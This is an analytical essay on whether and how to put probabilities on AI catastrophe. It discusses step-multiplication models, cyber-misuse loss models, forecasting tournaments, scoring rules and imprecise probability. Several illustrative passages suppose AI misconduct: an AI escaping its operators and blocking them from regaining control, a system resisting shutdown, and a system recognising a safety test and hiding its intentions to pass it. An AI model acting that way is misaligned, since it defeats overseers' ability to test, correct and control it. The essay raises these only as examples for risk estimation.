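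The steps may also be linked. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He saw six stages ahead and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between the stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that will help him later. If Silver had used 50% for the first stage, 70% for the second, 80% for the third and 90% for each of the last three, he would have arrived at about 20%. The steps in an AI forecast could be linked in the same way, since a system that is clever enough to escape its operators is probably also good at preventing them from regaining control.

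Modellers know about this problem, but fixing it takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that might be linked grows quickly, from ten pairs with five quantities to 45 with ten. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models of AI risk simply treat the quantities as independent, and that this is rarely justified.

The health economist Bates examined the effect of uncertain steps more systematically in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a prize competition. Bates adapted six steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose own first estimate for a catastrophe before 2070 was about 5%. The adapted version asks for the probability that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe at any date, given that someone has invented AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). A survey of 42 people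 interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, produced these averages:

| Step, given the steps before it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
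| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six multiplied together | 18.7% |

When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%, which is not far off.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, the computer randomly picked a respondent's answer for each of the six steps separately, then multiplied the answers. About half the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. One low answer is enough to make the product low, however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give 1.3%. The geometric mean of the results, which Bates calls the best estimate of the risk, was 1.6%.

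A geometric mean is the wrong average for most decisions. If a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance are equally credible, their geometric mean is 2%. But an insurer who covered many such cases would have to pay in about 20% of them, the ordinary average. With independent draws like those in the simulation, the ordinary average of the results must be about the 18.7% that Bates started from, so the simulation gives no reason to lower the estimate. It does show that a middling average can hide a split between very safe and very dangerous futures, and Bates sensibly recommends spending more on finding out which kind people face.

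Bates concedes that the method fails if the steps are correlated, and that the results can be no better than the opinions surveyed. Another problem is that the simulation combines different people's answers, even though someone who thinks a misaligned AI would be easy to contain may also think alignment is easy. It therefore produces sets of beliefs that perhaps nobody holds.

### Models of AI misuse

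Modellers have got further with crimes that people already commit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They followed a six-step method set out in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each kind of attack, they estimated the expected loss per year by multiplying four things:

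number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of these numbers modestly, to 240 groups, 12 attempts per group, a 6% success rate and $1.1 million per success, the expected loss nearly doubles to about $190 million a year.

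Murray and colleagues first estimated these quantities for attackers without AI, using intelligence on cyber threats, case studies and expert review. They then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to estimate the effect of AI. Experts estimated how much each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Because each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, human experts did this for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

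In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. In the other two, it was lower. Murray and colleagues attribute the lower losses partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their tendency to give too narrow a range, which excluded the most expensive outcomes from the average.

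Human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the model's answers for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences grew when the estimates were multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss was in some cases more than ten times that of the experts simulated by the model. Participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* saw promise in simulated experts because human experts are scarce, but the paper also warns of circularity, since the systems giving the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

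Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they think the comparisons can already help with questions such as which part of an attack defenders should try hardest to stop. They also handled correlation better than Bates did, because each of their simulation runs takes all its estimates from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with other experts'.

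Cyber modellers can start from a record of real attacks, which modellers of extinction lack. The record is poor because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. A kind of attack that has never occurred has no record, and Murray and colleagues say that modelling it would need a different approach. Their models estimate an average yearly loss, not the probability of a catastrophe. The researchers left out how defenders would respond and did not separately model the rare attacks that might cause most of the damage.

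No one can yet check a model of an AI catastrophe against outcomes, as an insurer checks a flood model against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests weaker checks, such as changing one input at a time to see whether the result changes sharply. A model that passes these checks is less fragile but may still be wrong.

### The 2022 tournament and later surveys

Without a usable record or a tested model, a forecaster has to rely on judgement. The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements about human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. According to *Results from the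 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation and had incentives both to forecast well and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. No one can pay out a prize after human extinction, so for the long-term questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures too low to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. The two groups also disagreed about smaller catastrophes. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* relays figures from *The Economist* that put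 the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 12% for AI experts and 2.1% for superforecasters.

Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and the prize money. A later study by the institute traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold. They praise the tournament as open and well run, which makes the result more damaging to the case for relying on such forecasts. If the participants had evidence that could settle the matter, a contest designed to reward persuasion should have brought the groups closer together.

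Answers of this kind can also depend on how the question is asked. titotal quotes a survey in which the institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction through AI by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. The respondents were members of the public, and trained forecasters might answer more consistently. But at least one way of asking must have produced answers that were far off.

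People may also overestimate rare events out of modesty. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. He feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything here, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000.

Some of the tournament's other questions had answers by mid-2025, so participants' forecasts could be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 such questions and reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's summary of the report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, adds that participants underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. Language models did much better than participants had expected on tests of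 mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

This weakens one argument for the lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who gave the estimates some weight should prefer the superforecasters, because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. In this tournament they did not, at least on the questions that have been resolved. But people who misjudge how fast AI improves can still be right about whether it will kill everyone, so the 38 answers don't show whether 0.38% or 3% was closer to the truth.

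The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth round of a long-running panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists answered questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly through AI. Their answers can therefore be compared with the tournament's figures for catastrophe, but not with those for extinction.

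AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Tokson writes that a majority of AI experts do so, which matches only the top of that range. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't. They also suspect AI researchers of bias, since many enter the field because they believe AI will change the world. Surveying more researchers would not remove a bias they share.

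### What a track record can show

A forecaster's track record is weaker evidence the more a new question differs from the earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who predicts elections very accurately and then predicts, without any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They also argue mathematically that even a long track record would not show that a forecaster overestimates small probabilities.

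The argument depends on how forecasts are scored. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If the event does not occur, a forecast of 1% has a penalty of 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, and a forecast of one in a million has a penalty of almost exactly zero. The second forecast is ten thousand times lower, but its penalty is only 0.0001 smaller. The log score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, penalizes confident mistakes more severely, but the difference here is still only about 0.01.

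Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred. The cautious forecaster's extra penalty on those events is small, and averaging it over all events makes it a hundred times smaller.

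Chance also affects the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the score on a single forecast at about 0.1, so after N forecasts the average still varies by about the square root of 0.1/N. The better forecaster becomes visible only when this has shrunk to the size of the extra penalty:

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra penalty on events below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.000033 |
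| Average extra penalty over all events | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Forecasts needed | about 160 million | about 900 billion |

These match the orders of magnitude that Narayanan and Kapoor give, 10⁸ for the log score and 10¹² for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from a forecasting record.

That conclusion is too strong, because in their example the two forecasters predict different events. Most of the noise comes from ordinary events they would have agreed on. If both predict the same events, luck on the ordinary ones affects both equally and cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough under either score, of which about 1,000 would concern events with a true probability below 1%.

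A large exaggeration is even easier to detect. An examiner can ignore the overall score and look only at the forecasts of 1%. Suppose the cautious forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events, when the true chance of each was one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about five of the events should have happened, and the chance of none happening would be less than 1%. When none happens, the examiner has good reason to think the forecaster exaggerates.

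For AI, the case against relying on a track record therefore rests more on the lack of a suitable reference class than on the mathematics of scoring. An examiner would need hundreds of rare events whose outcomes are already known and which resemble extinction through AI closely enough for forecasting skill to carry over. The tournament has supplied only 38 outcomes of any kind.

The log score also penalizes errors unequally. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, and later successes can't offset it. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that someone with a wide range of estimates does best to report the higher end. They say in a note that, strictly, the best choice under this score is the average of the range. But if someone thinks that one in a million and 1% are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure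 and 5,000 times the lower one.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts, only in words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and readers may take that word to mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Numbers also allow others to catch inconsistencies that a phrase like "very unlikely" can hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction through AI at one in a million. She would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, and she thinks such an attack is 1% likely. These three figures cannot all be right, because the chance that the attack happens and extinction follows would be 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total.

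The defenders add that forecasts are useful because they change as news comes in. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were printing confident predictions both ways. The invasion began on 24 February. AI forecasters could say in advance which events would raise or lower their estimates, so that officials could watch for them. People who were repeatedly surprised by AI's progress would also gradually lose credibility.

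This is a good case for asking forecasters about AI, but it is stronger for some questions than for others. The Ukrainian question had an answer within three months, and there are many past invasions to compare it with. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which of her beliefs is wrong. She can make them consistent by raising her total to one in 50,000, or by deciding that the cyberattack would worry her less than she thought.

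### When a number is good enough

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence in a probability into three dimensions: how reliable the evidence for it is, how widely reasonable people disagree about it, and how much new information could change it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite them, judge that forecasts of extinction from AI are weak on the first two.

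The third dimension matters for timing. Suppose a laboratory estimates a 5% chance that a new system will disobey an order to shut down, and a test next week could change the estimate to 1% or 30%. It would usually be wise to wait for the test before releasing the system. If no test could change the estimate for years, waiting would achieve little. But a stable estimate is not always well supported. The probability of heads stays at 50% because people know all they need to about coins, whereas the tournament's estimates may have stayed the same because nobody had evidence strong enough to change them.

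A danger should count as a quantifiable risk only if its probability rests on a count of similar cases, including those in which nothing went wrong, or on a model whose earlier results matched events. Other competent people with the same evidence should arrive at roughly the same number, whether asked for a percentage or odds. If the number comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps, the calculation should account for how those steps depend on each other.

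The probability should also be for the event that the decision is about. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a Metaculus forecast in which more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate-level exams. A minister who used it as the chance that machines would soon be able to do most people's work would be applying it to a different event.

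How accurate the number has to be depends on its use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that the same model may be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. Suppose one model puts the yearly losses from AI-assisted ransomware at $2 billion and another at $20 billion, but in both, better email filters would prevent more damage than faster backups. A government can use either model to decide which to pay for first, but it can't use them to enforce a ban on any AI system expected to cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, because the two estimates fall on opposite sides of that limit.

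By these standards, the error rate of a well-tested X-ray program is a justified probability. The cyber models can already help to rank defences, though their dollar figures are not yet reliable. The extinction estimates meet hardly any of the standards. They would not justify even a decision that would be the same at 0.38% and at 3%, because the tournament gave no reason to think that the true probability lies between these two medians.

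## Choosing between one number, a range and no number

Someone who has to report on a possible AI catastrophe without good evidence for its probability can give a single best guess, a range or no figure. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued about this choice for a century, mostly using coins, urns and bets as examples. Many of them are Bayesians, who work with subjective probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational person has exactly one probability for every claim, however little she knows about it.

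### The case for always using one number

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave this view its best-known form in 1954. He inferred people's beliefs from their choices, which others can observe. Suppose an official can choose between two tickets. One pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2040, and the other pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If the urn holds 50 red balls, she takes the urn ticket, and if it holds none, she takes the AI ticket. If she doesn't mind which ticket she gets when the urn holds seven red balls, her probability of a catastrophe by 2040 is 7%.

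Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she had one definite probability for every event. Milton Friedman relied on this when he denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. Phillips-Robins quotes him as saying that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

One of Savage's conditions, completeness, requires a person comparing any two options to prefer one or find them equally good. An official who can't decide between the tickets for any number of red balls from two to thirty breaks this condition. Much of the later dispute is about whether that makes her irrational.

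The other main argument for numbers concerns a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which one side loses money whatever happens. Imagine a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 20%. She thinks it could start only by accident or by deliberate misuse, and she gives each of these 5%. Her numbers do not add up. She should think $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if either kind of catastrophe happens, and $5 a fair price for a ticket on one kind alone. A bookmaker sells her the broad ticket and buys the two narrow ones from her. If only the first catastrophe counts, her results are:

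| | Accident | Misuse | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the broad ticket for $20 | +$80 | +$80 | −$20 |
| She sells the accident ticket for $5 | −$95 | +$5 | +$5 |
| She sells the misuse ticket for $5 | +$5 | −$95 | +$5 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss. Two mathematicians independently proved in 1955 that prices which obey the rules cannot lead to such a loss.

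This is a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't tell the forecaster which numbers to have. She could lower her 20% to 10%, or raise each 5% to 10%. A person who says 1% and a person who says 90% are equally safe from the bookmaker if their other numbers are consistent with that one. The argument also assumes that she will buy and sell a ticket at the same price. If she would pay no more than $1 for the broad ticket and sell it for no less than $30, the bookmaker has no sure way to profit from trading it with her. She can also refuse to bet at all. Her loss also depends on which side the bookmaker takes, because the same inconsistent prices would earn her $10 for certain if the bets were reversed.

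### Whether a policymaker can refuse to bet

Phillips-Robins concedes that most people would refuse a decision theorist's bet on some outlandish event, but he argues that they cannot avoid ordinary decisions. Someone invited to a restaurant during a Covid outbreak has to go or not go. People may say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work, and he infers that they consider the chance negligible. A policymaker who does nothing about climate change has likewise implicitly bet that acting would cost more than it was worth. He therefore calls deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking.

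He is right that a minister can't avoid choosing, but her choice reveals at most a wide range of probabilities. Take a law that costs $1 billion and would be certain to prevent an AI catastrophe costing $500 billion. If the minister compares only expected costs and supports the law, she acts as if the probability of the catastrophe is somewhere between 0.2% and 100%. Her other choices might narrow that range, but only if a single probability fits all of them. If she voted for the law because her party did, her vote reveals nothing about her beliefs.

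Phillips-Robins writes that if policymakers choose wrongly, reality will "make a book against them". This is only loosely comparable to a Dutch book, which loses the bettor money whatever happens. A minister who rejects the law loses only if the catastrophe comes, and that loss would not show that her beliefs were inconsistent.

Elster's point about Norway in the year 3000, that a person can state a probability without having reason to act on it, also holds for probabilities inferred from choices. A dog that waits for a car to pass behaves as if it had estimated the chance of being hit. An observer could calculate a figure from the dog's behaviour, but a town would have no reason to use it to set a speed limit. Similarly, a probability inferred from the minister's vote describes the minister, and if she cited it to defend her vote, she would be using her choice to justify itself.

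Even someone forced to bet can have good reason to state odds that differ from her beliefs. The Stanford article considers bets on statements of logic, and the same problem arises in betting on whether a large number is prime. Suppose she must price a ticket that pays $100 if it is. The answer is already fixed, so at any price between $0 and $100, an opponent who knows the answer can take money from her for certain. Only a price of exactly $0 or $100 could prevent this. But if she has not done the calculation, either price would misdescribe what she knows, because it would express complete confidence.

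The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule object that probabilities extracted from people "by brute force" have no credible basis, partly because people reason badly about chance. Phillips-Robins answers that the same biases distort the rules of thumb that would replace the numbers, and that officials can work systematically and improve their estimates as they learn more, instead of relying on snap guesses. This deals well with the complaint about bias but less well with the lack of evidence, because officials can improve an estimate only if they can find out that it was wrong, and they have little chance of doing so with forecasts of extinction. Phillips-Robins wants officials to treat calculations about extreme risks as a guide to the direction policy should take, not as definitive answers.

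### Ellsberg's urn

If people always chose as if they had one probability for each event, the numbers inferred from their different choices would at least agree. Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which they often do not. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person draws one marble, and may first choose between tickets A and B, and then between tickets C and D:

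| Ticket | Pays $100 if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people choose ticket A (which wins on red) over B (blue), and D (blue or yellow) over C (red or yellow). If they simply wanted the better chance of winning, choosing A would mean they think red is more likely than blue. Choosing D would mean they think blue is more likely than red, since yellow wins with both C and D. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The choices do make sense for someone who wants to avoid depending on the unknown proportion of blue to yellow, because A and D are the tickets whose chances they know.

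*Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that many experimental subjects choose this way, although some experiments found the pattern to be less common than people usually think. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people may suspect the experimenter has filled the urn against them, because in real life a stranger who offers a bet often has some advantage. Someone with this suspicion could have precise probabilities and still choose A and D.

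A strict Bayesian can also accept that people choose this way and call it a mistake. But the urn undermines Friedman's claim as a description of how everyone behaves. It also suggests that a dislike of unknown odds won't always favour caution about AI. An official who dislikes unknown odds may fund flood walls, because she knows how often the river floods, and neglect a safeguard against an AI failure whose frequency nobody knows.

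### Equal chances for unknown things

Anyone who defends single numbers has to say which number to choose when there is no evidence. The traditional answer is the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to choose between them. The blogger Scott Alexander argues similarly in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), which criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. Alexander writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. He holds that anyone who gives another figure is claiming to know something and should present a specific case for it.

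The principle works well when there is one natural way to divide the possibilities. The faces of a die are alike, and the number of rivets in the Eiffel Tower is either odd or even. For AI, the answer depends on how someone happens to divide up the future:

- If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 1/2.
- If they are "catastrophe by accident", "catastrophe by misuse" and "no catastrophe", it is 2/3.
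- If catastrophe is one entry in a list of a hundred possible futures, it is 1/100.

The person knows the same things about AI in each case. She can't avoid this problem by giving 50% to every statement she is unsure of, either. If she gave 50% to human extinction through AI, 50% to permanent disempowerment without extinction, and 50% to neither, the total would be 150%. A bookmaker could then sell her a ticket on each outcome for $50, and she would be certain to lose $50 overall because exactly one ticket would pay her $100.

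Alexander himself argues against the 1/100 answer. He imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens might want to study people, buy uranium, convert humanity to their religion or settle on Venus, and a clever writer could extend the list until "the aliens kill all humans" was one item in a hundred. Alexander says such a list wouldn't show that the danger is 1%, because the items are not equally specific or equally likely. A list of two items wouldn't show that it is 50% either, because "the aliens kill everyone" is one particular outcome and "they do something else" covers all the others.

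He could reply that the 50% is meant for statements like the one about bloxors, where one doesn't know what the words mean, and not for AI, where he puts the chance of extinction at 33% after long thought. But then the rule hardly ever applies, because anyone who understands the words "AI catastrophe" is no longer totally uncertain. The rule can stop people from treating their uncertainty as evidence for a low number, but they can't use it to choose a number.

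Quantities cause the same difficulty. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a research programme will take between one and ten years. If she spreads her probability evenly over the years, the chance that it finishes within about 1.8 years is 9%. But she could equally well say that the programme will complete between 10% and 100% of its work each year. If she spreads her probability evenly over those speeds, the chance that it completes more than 55% a year, and so finishes within about 1.8 years, is 50%. Duration and speed describe the same fact, and she has no reason to prefer one over the other.

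### What a range represents

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga imagines a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste from a bag. He considers 54%, 91% and 18% as probabilities that the next object will be toothpaste, and it is hard to see what could justify any of them. Elga goes on to defend single numbers, but the example shows why many philosophers prefer ranges.

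The theory of imprecise probability represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which every member has a precise opinion. If the members' probabilities for an event run from 10% to 50%, the person is sure of whatever they all agree on, for instance that the event is less likely than drawing a card that isn't a spade (75%), and has no settled view where they differ. The range describes the person's belief, so it can be as poorly founded as a single number. In bounded uncertainty, by contrast, evidence shows that the probability cannot lie outside the range.

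A range can express how much evidence someone has. If a coin has landed heads in about half of many thousands of tosses, its chance of heads is close to 50%. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, the principle of insufficient reason also gives 50%, while a range might run from almost 0 to almost 100%. Orthodox Bayesians can also distinguish the two coins, because a few more tosses would barely change the first 50% but could change the second a good deal. However, this difference gives a person no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin, though many people would.

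Sometimes a range can be calculated from test results. Suppose tests show that one safeguard on an AI system fails in 10% of attacks and another fails in 5%, but nobody has tested them together. If no attack defeats both, they fail together in 0% of attacks. If every attack that defeats the stronger safeguard also defeats the weaker one, they fail together in 5%. The tests therefore support a range from 0 to 5%, and reporting the single figure of 0.5% requires assuming that the failures are independent.

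Ranges also preserve disagreements that an average can distort. Two experts might agree that a pair of safeguards fail independently but disagree about how likely each is to fail. One gives each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 1/9. The other gives each a 2/3 chance, so the chance that both fail is 4/9. Averaging their forecasts gives each safeguard a 1/2 chance of failing and a 5/18 chance, or about 28%, that both fail. If the failures were independent, the chance that both fail would be 25%. The averaged forecast therefore implies that the safeguards tend to fail together, which both experts deny.

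### Learning from evidence

When new evidence arrives, each committee member revises his or her own figure by the usual Bayesian rule. Take the question of whether a new AI system would resist being shut down, with opinions running from 10% to 50%. In a test, a system that would resist has a 20% chance of behaving well, and a system that would not resist has a 90% chance. If the system behaves well, the member who started at 10% calculates:

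(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

The member who started at 50% moves to about 18%, so the range is now 2.4% to 18%. If the system behaves badly, the range becomes 47% to 89% instead. The evidence moves the range a long way in both cases, but in the second it does not narrow it.

Someone who starts with a range from 0 to 100% can't learn anything from the test. However many good results come in, the range still includes opinions that started so close to 100% that they remain near it. The range therefore stays at 0 to 100%, which philosophers call belief inertia. A slightly narrower starting range avoids this problem. If the opinions run from 1% to 99%, five good results in independent tests bring the highest down to about 5%. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that a range covering everything is useless in practice and recommended ranges that cover nearly everything. Philosophers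 still disagree about how far the problem extends. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* treats it as quite general, while Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs escapes it.

For AI, a range may hardly narrow for a more practical reason. The calculation assumed that a system which would resist shutdown has only a 20% chance of passing the test. If the system could recognise the test and hide its intentions, that chance might be as high as 90%, the same as for a harmless system. A committee member who believes this learns nothing when the system passes, so someone who started at 50% stays there. If the committee includes people with each view of the test, its range after a good result runs from 2.4% to 50%. To lower the upper end, the developers would have to find out how well the test catches systems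 that hide their intentions, which they could not learn by repeating it.

Evidence can turn a precise probability into a range, an effect called dilation. In the philosopher Roger White's puzzle, a friend paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. She then writes a statement you know nothing about on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and tosses the coin. Before you look, your probability of heads is 50%. You then see the statement facing up, so the coin landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Your probability that the statement is true runs from 0 to 100%, so your probability of heads now does too. The same would have happened if you had seen the denial. Dilation conflicts with the idea that free information never hurts. But Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar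 losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so dilation is weaker evidence against ranges than it seemed.

### Options that nobody can rank

Ranges also leave some options unranked. Take again the $100 million safeguard against a $1 billion loss whose probability is known only to be between 1% and 99%. A $5 million discount would not help an official decide whether to buy it, because the expected result would still run from $85 million worse to $895 million better than doing without it. The official is undecided rather than indifferent, because if the two options had seemed exactly equal, even a small discount would have settled the choice.

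Supporters of ranges think this is right, since the evidence doesn't show which option is better. Elga objects that such a person may turn down free money. Suppose the person is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin about which nothing is known. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each has an expected value somewhere between −$10 and $15, so the person may reasonably refuse the first and then the second, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

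Elga claimed that no decision rule for ranges could forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers found one that does, and he acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions about rational choice were too strong anyway. The example is still a useful warning that a government that assesses each AI programme separately may reject two that cover opposite possibilities, even though adopting both would have brought a net benefit whichever possibility came true.

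An analyst with thin evidence should report a range if she can defend both ends of it, as with the two safeguards. If she has picked the ends by feel, she has replaced one unsupported number with two. She may still give a single best guess, as long as she presents it as an opinion. If she can't defend any range narrower than 0 to 100%, a reader learns no more from it than from "I don't know". She can then leave out the number and report what she does know, such as which safeguards would make the disaster less likely.

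### Different standards for stating a number

Readers also need to know what a number is meant to include. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that many disagreements about AI come from different conventions about this. Some people follow "inside view norms" and report what their own model of the world implies. Others follow "Knightian norms" and first adjust the figure for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. For example, someone who cannot imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance of cooperation at 10% or 30%, because her imagination is a poor guide. "Model error" might be a clearer term, since Ngo is willing to put a percentage on the unknown part, which is not how Knight would have used the idea.

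Ngo gives several reasons why a model of the distant future may have gaps. The question may be ambiguous. Someone in 1923 who asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years had probably not considered whether people who had merged with machines would count as human. The question may also be confused, like asking how much phlogiston weighs. The forecaster may also be unable to conceive of the answer. In 1823, no one could have named computer science as the fastest-moving science of 2023.

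Ngo illustrates the quarrel with an imagined conversation. One person says that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 90%. The other asks how anyone could be so sure about something so unprecedented. The first replies that they have thought about it a great deal and see hardly any plausible way to survive. The second answers that nobody can forecast well enough to justify 90%, and both get frustrated. The first person meant to report the result of a model, but the second thought they were claiming to predict the future with at most a 10% chance of having missed something. They never discuss the reasons for thinking that survival is unlikely. Ngo writes that this kept happening in his own debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AI will probably kill everyone.

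Two people can use the same model and still report very different numbers. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe. One person has 80% confidence in it and would say 50% if it were wrong, so her overall figure is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The other has 10% confidence in it and would otherwise say 1%, so his overall figure is about 10%. Both need a second estimate for the case in which the model is wrong. Readers pointed out in the comments under the essay that doubts about a pessimistic model are reassuring only if there is a separate reason to expect things to go well.

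Ngo thinks the clearest report would have three parts, for instance 60% catastrophe, 20% no catastrophe and 20% unknown. People usually add the unknown part to whichever side does not have the burden of proof, which he admits is unprincipled. Two people with the same beliefs could then report different chances of catastrophe: 60% if they think the pessimists have to prove their case, or 80% if they think the developers have to prove their systems safe.

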